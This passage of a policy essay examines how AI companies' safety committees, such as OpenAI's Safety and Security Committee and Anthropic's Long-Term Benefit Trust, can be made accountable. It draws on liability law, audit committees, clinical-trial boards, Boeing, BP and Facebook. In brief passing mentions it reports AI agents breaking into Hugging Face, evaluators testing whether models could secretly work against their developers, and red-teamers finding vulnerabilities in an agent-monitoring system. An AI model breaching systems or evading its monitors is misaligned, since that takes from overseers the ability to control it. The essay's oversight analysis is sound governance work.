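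The association argued that it owed Snyder no duty of care because it had never handled his blood or dealt with him. The court disagreed, reasoning that the harm was foreseeable and grave, that blood banks had to follow the association's standards to keep its accreditation, and that hospitals and even governments relied on those standards. The association had "sought and cultivated" its responsibility for safe blood. It also represented the blood banks' interests, which weakened its claim to a public body's immunity.

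Much of this reasoning would fit a powerful safety committee. The SSC governs one company instead of an industry, but it has stronger powers over that company than the association had over any blood bank. But a California appeals court rejected a similar claim, brought on behalf of a child infected by a transfusion, in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999). The court emphasized that scientists still disagreed about the substitute test in 1984, and it worried that liability would discourage professional bodies from debating such questions. Experts disagree about AI risks at least as much, so California's law would be better than New Jersey's for committee members at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both in San Francisco.

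### The inspector who missed a fraud

The European litigation over PIP breast implants concerned a reviewer that the manufacturer had deceived. PIP, a French company, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid it from inspectors. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system under EU law, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across Europe. The fraud came to light in 2010.

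Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that surprise inspections or a look at PIP's delivery records would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to be suspicious.

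French courts judged the same inspections differently. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, partly because the lower court had not properly considered whether PIP had bought too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was a victim of the fraud.

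The courts disagreed mainly about what should count as a warning sign. If executives hid a bad test result from an AI safety committee, its members would have a good defence under the *Schmitt* approach if the rest of the file looked normal. Their defence would be weaker if every earlier model had come with a test for hacking skills and this one did not. But TÜV Rheinland held an official role under a law meant to protect patients, and no law gives the SSC or the LTBT such a role. The outside verifiers that California plans to approve under SB 813 would resemble TÜV Rheinland more closely.

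### Members who could have stopped it

The greatest risk of personal liability for SSC members may come from a California condominium case, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A resident had installed outdoor lights because of burglaries nearby. The association's board knew about the crime but ordered her to disconnect them. That night, an intruder raped and robbed her in the dark. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors as well as the association, because holding office does not shield people from liability for their own carelessness.

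Under the court's ruling, directors are liable only if they took part in the wrong, or if they knew or had reason to know that something under their control could injure the plaintiff and failed to act as a prudent person would. If the SSC received a memo explaining that a model could help amateurs attack hospitals, and its members let the model launch without safeguards, the danger was arguably under their control. Anthropic's trustees could answer that they had no power to halt a launch, and an outside adviser would have an even stronger defense.

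Even the SSC's members would have further defences. They could argue that a criminal caused the harm, that they reasonably trusted the company's safeguards, or that halting the launch would have left hospitals without a tool for finding their weaknesses. The family might prefer to sue the Foundation, because its stake in OpenAI is worth far more than any member's savings.

### Who would pay?

Delaware lets a company or charity pay a director's legal costs, and usually any damages, if the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving its interests. In a suit on the organization's own behalf, it can normally pay only the legal costs, since otherwise it would be paying damages to itself. Directors' and officers' insurance can cover those damages. Delaware lets a trust indemnify its trustees for anything except wilful misconduct. But the only known asset of Anthropic's Long-Term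 Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a share with no economic rights, so an indemnity from the trust alone would be worth little. The trustees would need Anthropic or an insurer to agree to cover them.

Advisers have to negotiate their own legal protection from the company. Without it, an adviser could win a lawsuit and still owe her lawyers a great deal of money. She also has to consider whether the protection would continue after she resigns, because a company that could withdraw it could put pressure on anyone thinking of leaving in protest.

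Insurance may not cover the most serious cases. Directors' policies commonly exclude bodily injury, which companies insure through general liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an exclusion for directors' policies that applies to any use, deployment or development of AI. A committee member whose organization had both the usual bodily injury exclusion and Verisk's clause could have no coverage under either policy if a chatbot contributed to a death.

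These exclusions are not universal. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought US regulators' permission to offer them, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. In October 2025, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed that figure. Neither report established whether the SSC's members or Anthropic's trustees have cover without such an exclusion.

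### Should members face personal liability?

People who favour liability argue that committee members who cannot be sued are more likely to neglect their work. A member could save time by approving a model without reading the file, and she would lose nothing by it. The company would still be liable for an accident, but that gives her little reason to read more carefully. A 2011 study of Canadian companies by Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou offers some support for this concern. It found that investors reacted worse to acquisitions by companies whose directors and officers had more liability insurance. However, companies already planning risky acquisitions may have bought more insurance.

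Opponents reply that liability drives away the people a committee most needs. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. Insurance for directors was already becoming expensive, and companies warned that they would lose good candidates. The next year, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions. A machine-learning professor who has only a salary and a house has even more reason to refuse a seat than a wealthy executive.

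Liability can also make advice defensive. A 1996 study by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that hospital spending on elderly Americans with serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9% in states that limited doctors' liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The doctors had apparently been ordering care that protected them more than their patients. A safety committee that fears lawsuits might likewise demand tests that look good in court and attach so many warnings to each approval that executives stop reading them. But an unnecessary delay to a powerful model may harm the public much less than an unnecessary launch, so some defensiveness could be worthwhile.

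Personal liability is a poor way to compensate victims because the sums are too large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member earns $200,000 a year and faces a 1% annual chance of a $50 million judgment. Her expected loss is $500,000 a year, so she would be foolish to serve without insurance. With full insurance she might accept, but she would then have little reason to fear a judgment and be careful. If the law instead capped her liability at two years' pay and banned insurance for it, her expected loss would be $4,000 a year. Many people would still take the job, and the risk of losing two years' pay would give them a reason to be careful. Victims would have to recover the rest from the company.

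California adopted a related compromise for volunteer directors of homeowners' associations, who had been alarmed by *Frances T.* If the association carries a minimum amount of insurance, they are not personally liable for ordinary carelessness beyond what the insurance covers. Injured people can still seek compensation from the insurance, and the volunteers do not risk their homes. An AI company could offer its committee similar protection if it had enough insurance or money of its own to pay the victims.

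The objections to liability are much weaker when a member knowingly allows a serious danger. Honest candidates don't need protection from liability for that, and a rule against it would not punish them for a difficult judgment that turned out badly. SSC members already face some risk of such liability. Anthropic's trustees may not, since Delaware law would allow their agreement to excuse even reckless indifference.

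## What do safety committees in other industries show?

Other industries have used independent committees for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Making committees formally more independent has had modest and disputed effects. Letting members see the evidence directly seems to matter more. The clearest examples of a committee stopping something dangerous come from clinical trials, where a board sees results that the company paying for the trial cannot.

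### Audit committees and the value of independence

An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditors. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. Members may not take fees from the company except for serving as directors. US stock exchanges had adopted a similar but looser rule in 1999. Because of these rules, researchers can compare hundreds of companies before and after they had to change their committees.

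In *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (2002), April Klein, an accounting scholar at New York University, tested whether companies with more independent audit committees showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Reported profit includes accruals, such as sales on credit, that have not yet brought in cash. Klein estimated the accruals each company should have had, given its sales and equipment, and treated the unexplained remainder as possible manipulation. This remainder was smaller when the audit committee was more independent. The difference was largest between companies where outsiders were a minority of the committee and the rest.

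Klein's *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2000), an early draft, estimates the size of the effect using 687 observations of large US companies from the early 1990s. Abnormal accruals were about a third smaller where independent directors held a majority on the audit committee, after allowing for company size, debt and other factors. Full independence, which the exchanges had just begun to require, made no detectable difference.

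The draft also found less evidence of manipulation in the dozen or so cases where an outside investor with at least 5% of the shares sat on the committee. Such investors lose money if the accounts are false, so they have a strong reason to check them. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, which protects them from one temptation but means they need some other motive to be vigilant. Giving them shares would not obviously help, because shareholders can profit from a dangerous model but seldom profit from being deceived about their own company.

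Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, counted 16 studies of independent audit committees. Ten found no benefit from full independence and one had inconsistent results. Five found an improvement, but she considered three of those unreliable. A few studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than making every member independent. Romano, a law professor at Yale, was a critic of the Act and wanted Congress to make its requirement of full independence optional.

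Most of the early studies compared companies that had chosen their own committees, which creates the same self-selection problem as comparing AI companies with and without safety committees. Honest managers may prefer independent directors, and respected directors may avoid companies with dubious accounts.

Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee Composition Benefit Investors?*, tried to avoid this problem by studying companies that the 1999 rule forced to change. Of the 920 companies they followed, 536 did not meet the rule in 1998 and the other 384 already did. If independence improved accounts, the first group should have improved more than the second. Kim and Klein found no such difference in corrected accounts, fraud or abnormal accruals. Investors also did not bid up the affected companies' shares as the rule moved towards approval.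 However, nearly a third of companies still did not comply in 2002, and the Enron scandal broke during the year used as the "after" period.

Evidence from the 2002 reforms is more favourable. *The triangular relationship between audit committee characteristics, audit input and financial reporting quality* (Kim, Segal and colleagues, 2012) found that corrected accounts fell more at companies forced to change their committees than at similar companies that already complied. But the reforms also pushed companies to appoint a financial expert and at least three members, so expertise may have helped as much as independence. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2016) found that requiring a more independent board significantly reduced fraud, while requiring a fully independent audit committee had a weaker effect. A committee may achieve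 little if the board it reports to sides with management.

Even when a change is forced, simple comparisons can show effects that are probably not real. Black, Kim and Nasev (2020) demonstrated this problem for several standard methods, including simple comparisons, in a study of board reforms in South Korea.

Requiring independence can also leave a board knowing less about the company. According to *Board Structure Mandates*, a study of directors' home addresses, audit committee members lived further from headquarters after the reforms, and the quality of reported earnings fell most at companies that had lost the most nearby directors. Bowen and Taillard (2025) studied whole boards, comparing companies that had to replace directors to comply with the new rules with companies that could reclassify existing directors as independent. Return on assets in the first group fell by 2.7 percentage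 points relative to the second, apparently because the departing directors had understood the business. Profit is a poor measure of a safety committee's performance, but its members also need to understand the business.

Many directors who satisfy the legal test are still close to the chief executive. A study of about 2,000 US companies by Liesbeth Bruynseels and Eddy Cardinaels found that almost 40% had audit committee members with social ties to the chief executive, for example through a club or a charity's board (CPA Practice Advisor, 2014). At those companies, on average, nearly half of the committee's members had such ties. The study found more signs of profit manipulation where the ties were friendships, but not where they were professional.

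These studies support keeping management's allies from dominating a committee. They offer much less support for excluding everyone who has ever worked in the industry. That would be especially harmful in AI, because so many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for a company that builds them. The 1999 rule made former employees wait only three years, a requirement Paul Christiano would have met, since he left OpenAI in 2021 and joined its SSC in 2026.

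### Trial boards that see what the company cannot

The board that monitors a clinical trial is often formally less independent than Anthropic's trust. The sponsor, usually the drug company that pays for the trial, commonly chooses and pays the board's members, but the members see evidence that the sponsor does not.

In a typical large trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor's executives don't know who is taking the new drug and who is taking a placebo or an older treatment. This blinding stops people's hopes from influencing the results. At intervals, a statistician with no other role in running the trial prepares a report showing the deaths, side effects and benefits in each group. The monitoring board, usually a few doctors and at least one statistician, meets the sponsor to discuss practical matters, then discusses the report in private. It recommends that the sponsor continue,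 change or stop the trial, and reveals as little of the data as it can.

A board may recommend stopping a trial because the drug is doing harm, because it works so well that withholding it from the other patients would be wrong, or because the trial has little chance of showing a benefit. Looking at the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of finding one anyway, while five tests spread evenly over the trial have about a 14% chance of finding one at some point. Trials therefore set stricter thresholds for the early looks. Under a common rule devised by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, stopping for benefit at the first of five looks requires a result with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising by luck. At the last look, a chance of about 4 in 100 is low enough.

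These thresholds are advisory, and boards usually act on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. In the late 1980s, a US government trial tested whether widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would save the lives of heart attack survivors. In April 1989 the trial's board recommended stopping two of the drugs, after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

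In a clinical trial, the sponsor makes the final decision, even when a great deal of money is at stake. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive praised the heart drug torcetrapib to investors. Two days later, the trial's monitoring board told the company that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer ended the trial that day, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion when trading resumed. Nobody at Pfizer had seen the deaths by group before the board did, so the chief executive could praise the drug in good faith and nobody at the company could have softened the figures before the board read them.

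A sponsor that rejected such a recommendation would have to justify its decision to the hospitals' ethics committees and to the regulator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a trial itself. The board's advice therefore has much more influence than its formal power alone would give it.

Good access to data does not guarantee that a safety committee will make a good decision. In late 1999, the board monitoring a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx learned that 79 patients taking it had died or developed serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking an older drug, naproxen. The board let the trial finish. The difference might have arisen because naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group that could have settled the question. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after the board of a later, placebo-controlled trial recommended stopping that trial.

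Boards can also prompt a company to correct its public claims if they can report concerns to someone outside it. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board wrote to the company and to the government institute that had helped fund the trial, warning that the announcement might have relied on outdated data. The board did not need the company's permission to contact the institute. The institute published the concern within a day of the announcement, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% that week.

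Boards seldom stop trials early because a treatment is working. Victor Montori and colleagues found in 2005 that such trials made up 1.2% of the randomized trials published in leading medical journals between 2000 and 2004. In 2014 Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues reported on 1,017 trials approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. A quarter had ended early, most often because they had too few patients, which was the reason in about 10% of all the trials. Most trials a board reviews run to their planned end, so two formal requests for a delay do not by themselves suggest that the SSC is passive.

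### Boeing and BP had committees when accidents followed

Boeing's board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash. The company also set up a safety organization whose head reported to both the committee and Boeing's chief engineer. This gave the committee a source of information besides the chief executive. Shareholders who sued Boeing's directors said the board had lacked such a source before the crashes.

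On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair some rivets and that the four bolts securing it were missing when the plane was delivered. The workers had not recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff. They also criticized the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for failing to recognize repeated problems with Boeing's records.

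In February 2024, a separate expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. The panel had begun work before the door plug accident and did not investigate it. Some employees did not know which of several reporting systems to use, and some managers could investigate complaints from employees whose performance they evaluated. Executives could have told a director that Boeing had a thorough reporting system while the people building the planes were afraid to use it.

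The public findings contain little about what the Aerospace Safety Committee knew. Nobody had recorded the removal of this door plug, so the committee could not have learned about it. Audits had already identified the wider problem, though, and the committee could have asked about that, and perhaps did. Boeing might have had more accidents without the committee. The door plug accident shows that serious faults persisted more than four years after Boeing created the committee, but not how many faults the committee helped to correct.

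BP's board had a committee responsible for safety before the company's two worst accidents in the United States. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had relied too heavily on workers' injury rates to judge safety. Those rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, and can improve while a refinery's pipes and valves become more dangerous. The panel also criticized the board for failing to ensure that management had an effective system for preventing fires and explosions.

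BP responded by appointing an outside expert, Duane Wilson, to report to the board on how its US refineries were carrying out the panel's recommendations. This gave the board's committee independent information about refineries, but Wilson's task did not include offshore drilling. An internal BP document from December 2008 warned that engineers and operating staff in the Gulf of Mexico did not fully understand the risks of major accidents. It is unclear whether the committee saw that warning.

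In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. A presidential commission found that the crew had misread a crucial pressure test and that BP lacked adequate controls on decisions that saved time but added risk. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, had again focused more on personal injuries than on the warning signs of a major accident. Executives from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

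BP's committee could have studied accurate injury figures every month and still misjudged the danger. An AI company's committee could make a similar mistake if it mostly received figures on how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The SSC could not have learned anything from those figures about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### The privacy committee that Facebook had to accept

Boeing's board set up its committee voluntarily, while Facebook's privacy committee came from a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2012 the FTC had ordered Facebook not to mislead users about their privacy and to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy programme every two years. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported in 2017 that Facebook's controls were working. By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users.

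The FTC accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter oversight. The settlement, which a federal judge approved in April 2020, created a privacy committee of Facebook's board. This committee is separate from the Oversight Board, which reviews users' posts.

Managers may not sit on Facebook's privacy committee. According to the FTC's summary of the terms, an independent nominating committee chooses the members, who meet the outside assessor every quarter without management present. Removing a member without cause takes two-thirds of the voting shares. The FTC (2019) noted that Mark Zuckerberg controlled less than that, so he could not remove a member by himself, though he could block a removal. OpenAI's agreement with California gives Zico Kolter no comparable protection from removal as chair of the Safety and Security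 Committee (SSC).

The order also requires Facebook to appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme, and protects them by allowing only the committee to remove them. These officers and Zuckerberg must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the order. According to the FTC, anyone who makes a false certification risks individual civil and criminal penalties. The certifications give named people a duty that they cannot pass to the committee, so they do more for accountability than Facebook's statement in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) that privacy is "everyone's responsibility".

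But the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) settled any claims that Facebook's officers and directors had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it let Zuckerberg escape responsibility. Shareholders later alleged that Facebook had overpaid the FTC to protect him. The defendants settled that suit in July 2025, on the second day of the trial.

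In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of breaking its promises again. Facebook had told users that apps would lose access to their data after 90 days without use, but according to the FTC's proposed findings, some apps had kept receiving data since the feature began in April 2018. The FTC also proposed finding that coding errors had let children using Messenger Kids talk to people their parents had not approved. Meta disputed the accusations and went to court to stop the FTC from changing the order.

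Even if the FTC was right, these violations are weak evidence against the privacy committee. The Messenger Kids problem ended in July 2019, before the committee existed. The data sharing began two years before the judge approved the settlement, and Facebook disclosed it in July 2020, a few months after the approval. The new controls may even have helped the company find it.

The FTC said in 2023 that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. PwC had reported no such failure while Cambridge Analytica was collecting its data. The 2020 order forbade the new assessor to rely mainly on what management said and required it to gather and test evidence for itself. The comparison suggests that better access made the assessor more critical, but it is not conclusive because different people assessed the company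 at different times. Much less is publicly known about what the privacy committee did with the assessor's findings.

Based partly on those findings, the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the company's privacy programme fully complied with the order. The assessor reported to the FTC as well as to Meta. If the assessor had reported only to the privacy committee, the FTC might not have known about the problems.

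### What transfers to AI developers

An AI company could copy some of these arrangements without waiting for a new law or a better science of AI safety. It could let the people who test a model report directly to the committee, as a trial's statistician reports to the monitoring board. It could protect members from removal, as Facebook had to do, and require the chief executive to certify personally that the committee had received every important test result. Blinding would be harder to copy because executives and engineers need to see a model's failures to fix them, though they do not need to control what the committee sees.

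A trial board also has a comparison group, which no AI committee can easily reproduce. If more patients die on the drug than on the placebo, the board can estimate how likely it is that chance alone would produce such a difference. When a cyberattack follows the release of a model, nobody can observe what would have happened that month without the model. The company might compare users who have access with users who don't, but an attacker with access could harm people in either group or outside both.

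Trial boards also work best when harm builds up gradually, because members can then intervene after a few dozen deaths and prevent thousands. An AI developer could similarly give a model to a small group first, monitor it, and withdraw access if something went wrong. That would not help if the first serious misuse were a catastrophe, or if the company had published the model for anyone to download.

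Other committees can also rely on standards that their companies did not write. An audit committee applies accounting rules that every listed company must follow, and a trial's protocol specifies in advance what its investigators will measure. An AI safety committee mostly applies its own company's framework, which executives can revise when a model fails to meet it.

| Committee | Main standard | How failures become visible | Who can act from outside |
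|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | Accounting rules for all listed companies | Corrected accounts and fraud cases | The Securities and Exchange Commission and the stock exchange |
| Trial monitoring board | A protocol written before the trial | Deaths and side effects in each group | The FDA and ethics committees |
| Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee | Federal rules for designing and building aircraft | Accidents, inspections and reports from airlines | The FAA |
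| Facebook's privacy committee | The FTC's order | The assessor's reports and data shared against users' wishes | The FTC and a federal court |
| AI safety committee | Mostly the company's own framework | Misuse, test failures and leaks | State attorneys general, the EU and the courts |

The small number of AI developers makes it difficult to measure whether their committees work. Kim and Klein studied 920 companies and still could not detect a benefit from independence. Suppose ten AI developers each had a 2% chance of a serious failure every year, and safety committees could halve it. Over ten years, we would expect two failures without committees and one with them. Halving the risk would be very valuable, but a difference of one failure could easily be due to chance.

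AI safety committees also have weaker support from regulators. After the door plug accident, the FAA grounded similar planes within a day and later limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month. The FDA could immediately stop a trial if a drug company ignored its monitoring board's warning about deaths. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer or require it to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but no US federal agency has a comparable general power over AI releases. If OpenAI ignored an order from the SSC, California's attorney general would have to find out and then persuade a judge to intervene, perhaps after the model was already in use.

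## Which design features make a committee accountable?

A safety committee best holds a company accountable for a release when its members can see the test results themselves, they give their advice in writing, and a named executive has to defend the decision. Someone outside the company must also be able to act if the executive or the committee fails. All these features have drawbacks. The evidence for direct access to test results is fairly good, but the evidence for most of the others comes from single cases, other industries or reasoning about incentives.

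In a 2024 paper, Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out the choices a company faces when it creates an AI ethics board, from the board's legal form to its members' pay. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), Caputo argued that AI companies should protect their safety staff much as American law protects the governors of the Federal Reserve. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

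### Appointment and removal

Managers who can choose and dismiss a committee's members tend to end up with members who agree with them. Schuett and his co-authors suggest that a separate formation committee, with enough time and expertise, choose the first members, and that those members then choose their own successors. They would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member had made. Similarly, the trustees of Meta's Oversight Board can remove a member for misconduct but not for how that member decided a case.

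Caputo was more concerned about the people who supply a committee with information. Under OpenAI's rules in 2024, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, the membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees to tell it whether he was being careful. Caputo wanted the board to ratify appointments to the group and to the preparedness team that tested models, and he wanted the company to limit removals from both. Those protections would have given the board a say when OpenAI reorganized the preparedness team in 2026.

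But a committee that nobody can remove may not be accountable to anyone. The US Supreme Court raised this concern about government in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), when it ruled that the president must be able to dismiss the head of the federal consumer finance agency at will. Caputo accepts that protected officials slow decisions down. He thinks the delay is justified at an AI company, because the profit motive pulls its executives away from the public good, a pressure with no equivalent in the executive branch.

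A company can reduce the problem by letting a court or an attorney general remove a member for her conduct, such as never reading the files, while letting nobody remove her for her judgment, such as how she votes. Term length also matters. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) serve for one year, so a trustee who annoys the others could soon be out. A single five-year term would remove that pressure, but it would also keep a badly chosen trustee in place for five years. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and no appointment rule can avoid that. The studies of audit committees found only modest and disputed benefits from formal independence, so it probably achieves little without the other features.

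### Access to staff and test results

Management can mislead a committee without lying to it. Schuett and his co-authors point out that a company may withhold information, send it late, emphasize the wrong part or bury the important page in a long document. They add that disgruntled employees may exaggerate problems, and they recommend comparing several sources. They expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to be the most objective.

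Meta's Oversight Board had trouble getting full information from the company in 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that a programme called cross-check had exempted many prominent users from normal enforcement of Facebook's rules. The board had already asked about cross-check while considering Donald Trump's suspension, and it now complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming".

The best evidence for direct access comes from clinical trials, where the monitoring board gets its figures from a statistician rather than from the drug company's executives. An AI company could have its testers send their results to the committee and to their managers at the same time, and let committee members call any tester without going through her manager. This would take up members' time, and managers might order fewer tests if every bad result went straight to the committee. A list of required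 tests, fixed before anyone knows how the model performs, would make it harder for managers to cut back on testing.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could talk directly to staff. Under the plan, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports but could not cut a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

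Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators with employee-level access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Details of how a company trains a model can be trade secrets and also the evidence readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

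On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

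METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and organizations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes all three tiers.

OpenAI's programme, announced a month later, is narrower. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's alignment tests. Goodfire examines the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI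 approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees they can speak to.

If an OpenAI employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. The team also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

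Apollo's terms also allow it to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), calls the four organizations good choices but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

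Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report). A list of approved contacts will do little good if the people on it are afraid to talk, whoever is right about the dismissals.

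Reviewers with good access seem to find problems. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. An earlier exercise at Anthropic had a similar result. Short visits are less reliable. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

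OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release, but it depends largely on the company's leaders for evidence. It would make sense to connect it with evaluators, who have evidence but cannot stop a release. The committee could choose the evaluators, so that they would not owe their positions to the executives they are examining, and it could receive their findings before management can ask for redactions. According to the summary site Signal and Syntax, in April 2026 Anthropic gave the LTBT a larger role in outside reviews of its risk reports, which may be a step in this direction.

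### Money and experts

Committee members need help reviewing evidence even when they have full access to it. Members of outside ethics boards have all served part-time. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and the company paid each member $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting. The Policing Project, a separate organization, supplied staff and drafted the board's reports, which may partly explain why the board was much more active than most.

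A company that pays a committee directly can use the money as leverage. Schuett and his co-authors therefore prefer an arrangement like the one Meta uses for its Oversight Board, in which the company pays into a trust several years ahead. Meta, then called Facebook, started the trust with $130 million in 2019. Advance funding protects the board in any given year, but the protection weakens as the money runs down and members start to think about the next payment.

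A permanent staff would cost little by industry standards. Ten specialists at half a million dollars each would cost $5 million a year, and METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Duplication is a more serious objection. If the company already pays for an outside audit, a second one ordered by the committee may only repeat it. That is wasteful if the first audit was honest and complete, but the committee cannot know this without some way to check. No study has measured what a staff adds to a safety committee. The nearest evidence is research on audit committees, which found that having a financial expert sometimes helped more than full independence did.

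### Approval or objection

A committee may have to approve each release, or it may only be able to object. The two rules give the same result if every member votes, but they differ when someone is missing.

Suppose a committee has five members and needs three votes to act. Each member independently has a 60% chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. The table shows how often the committee stops a release.

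| | Dangerous model | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
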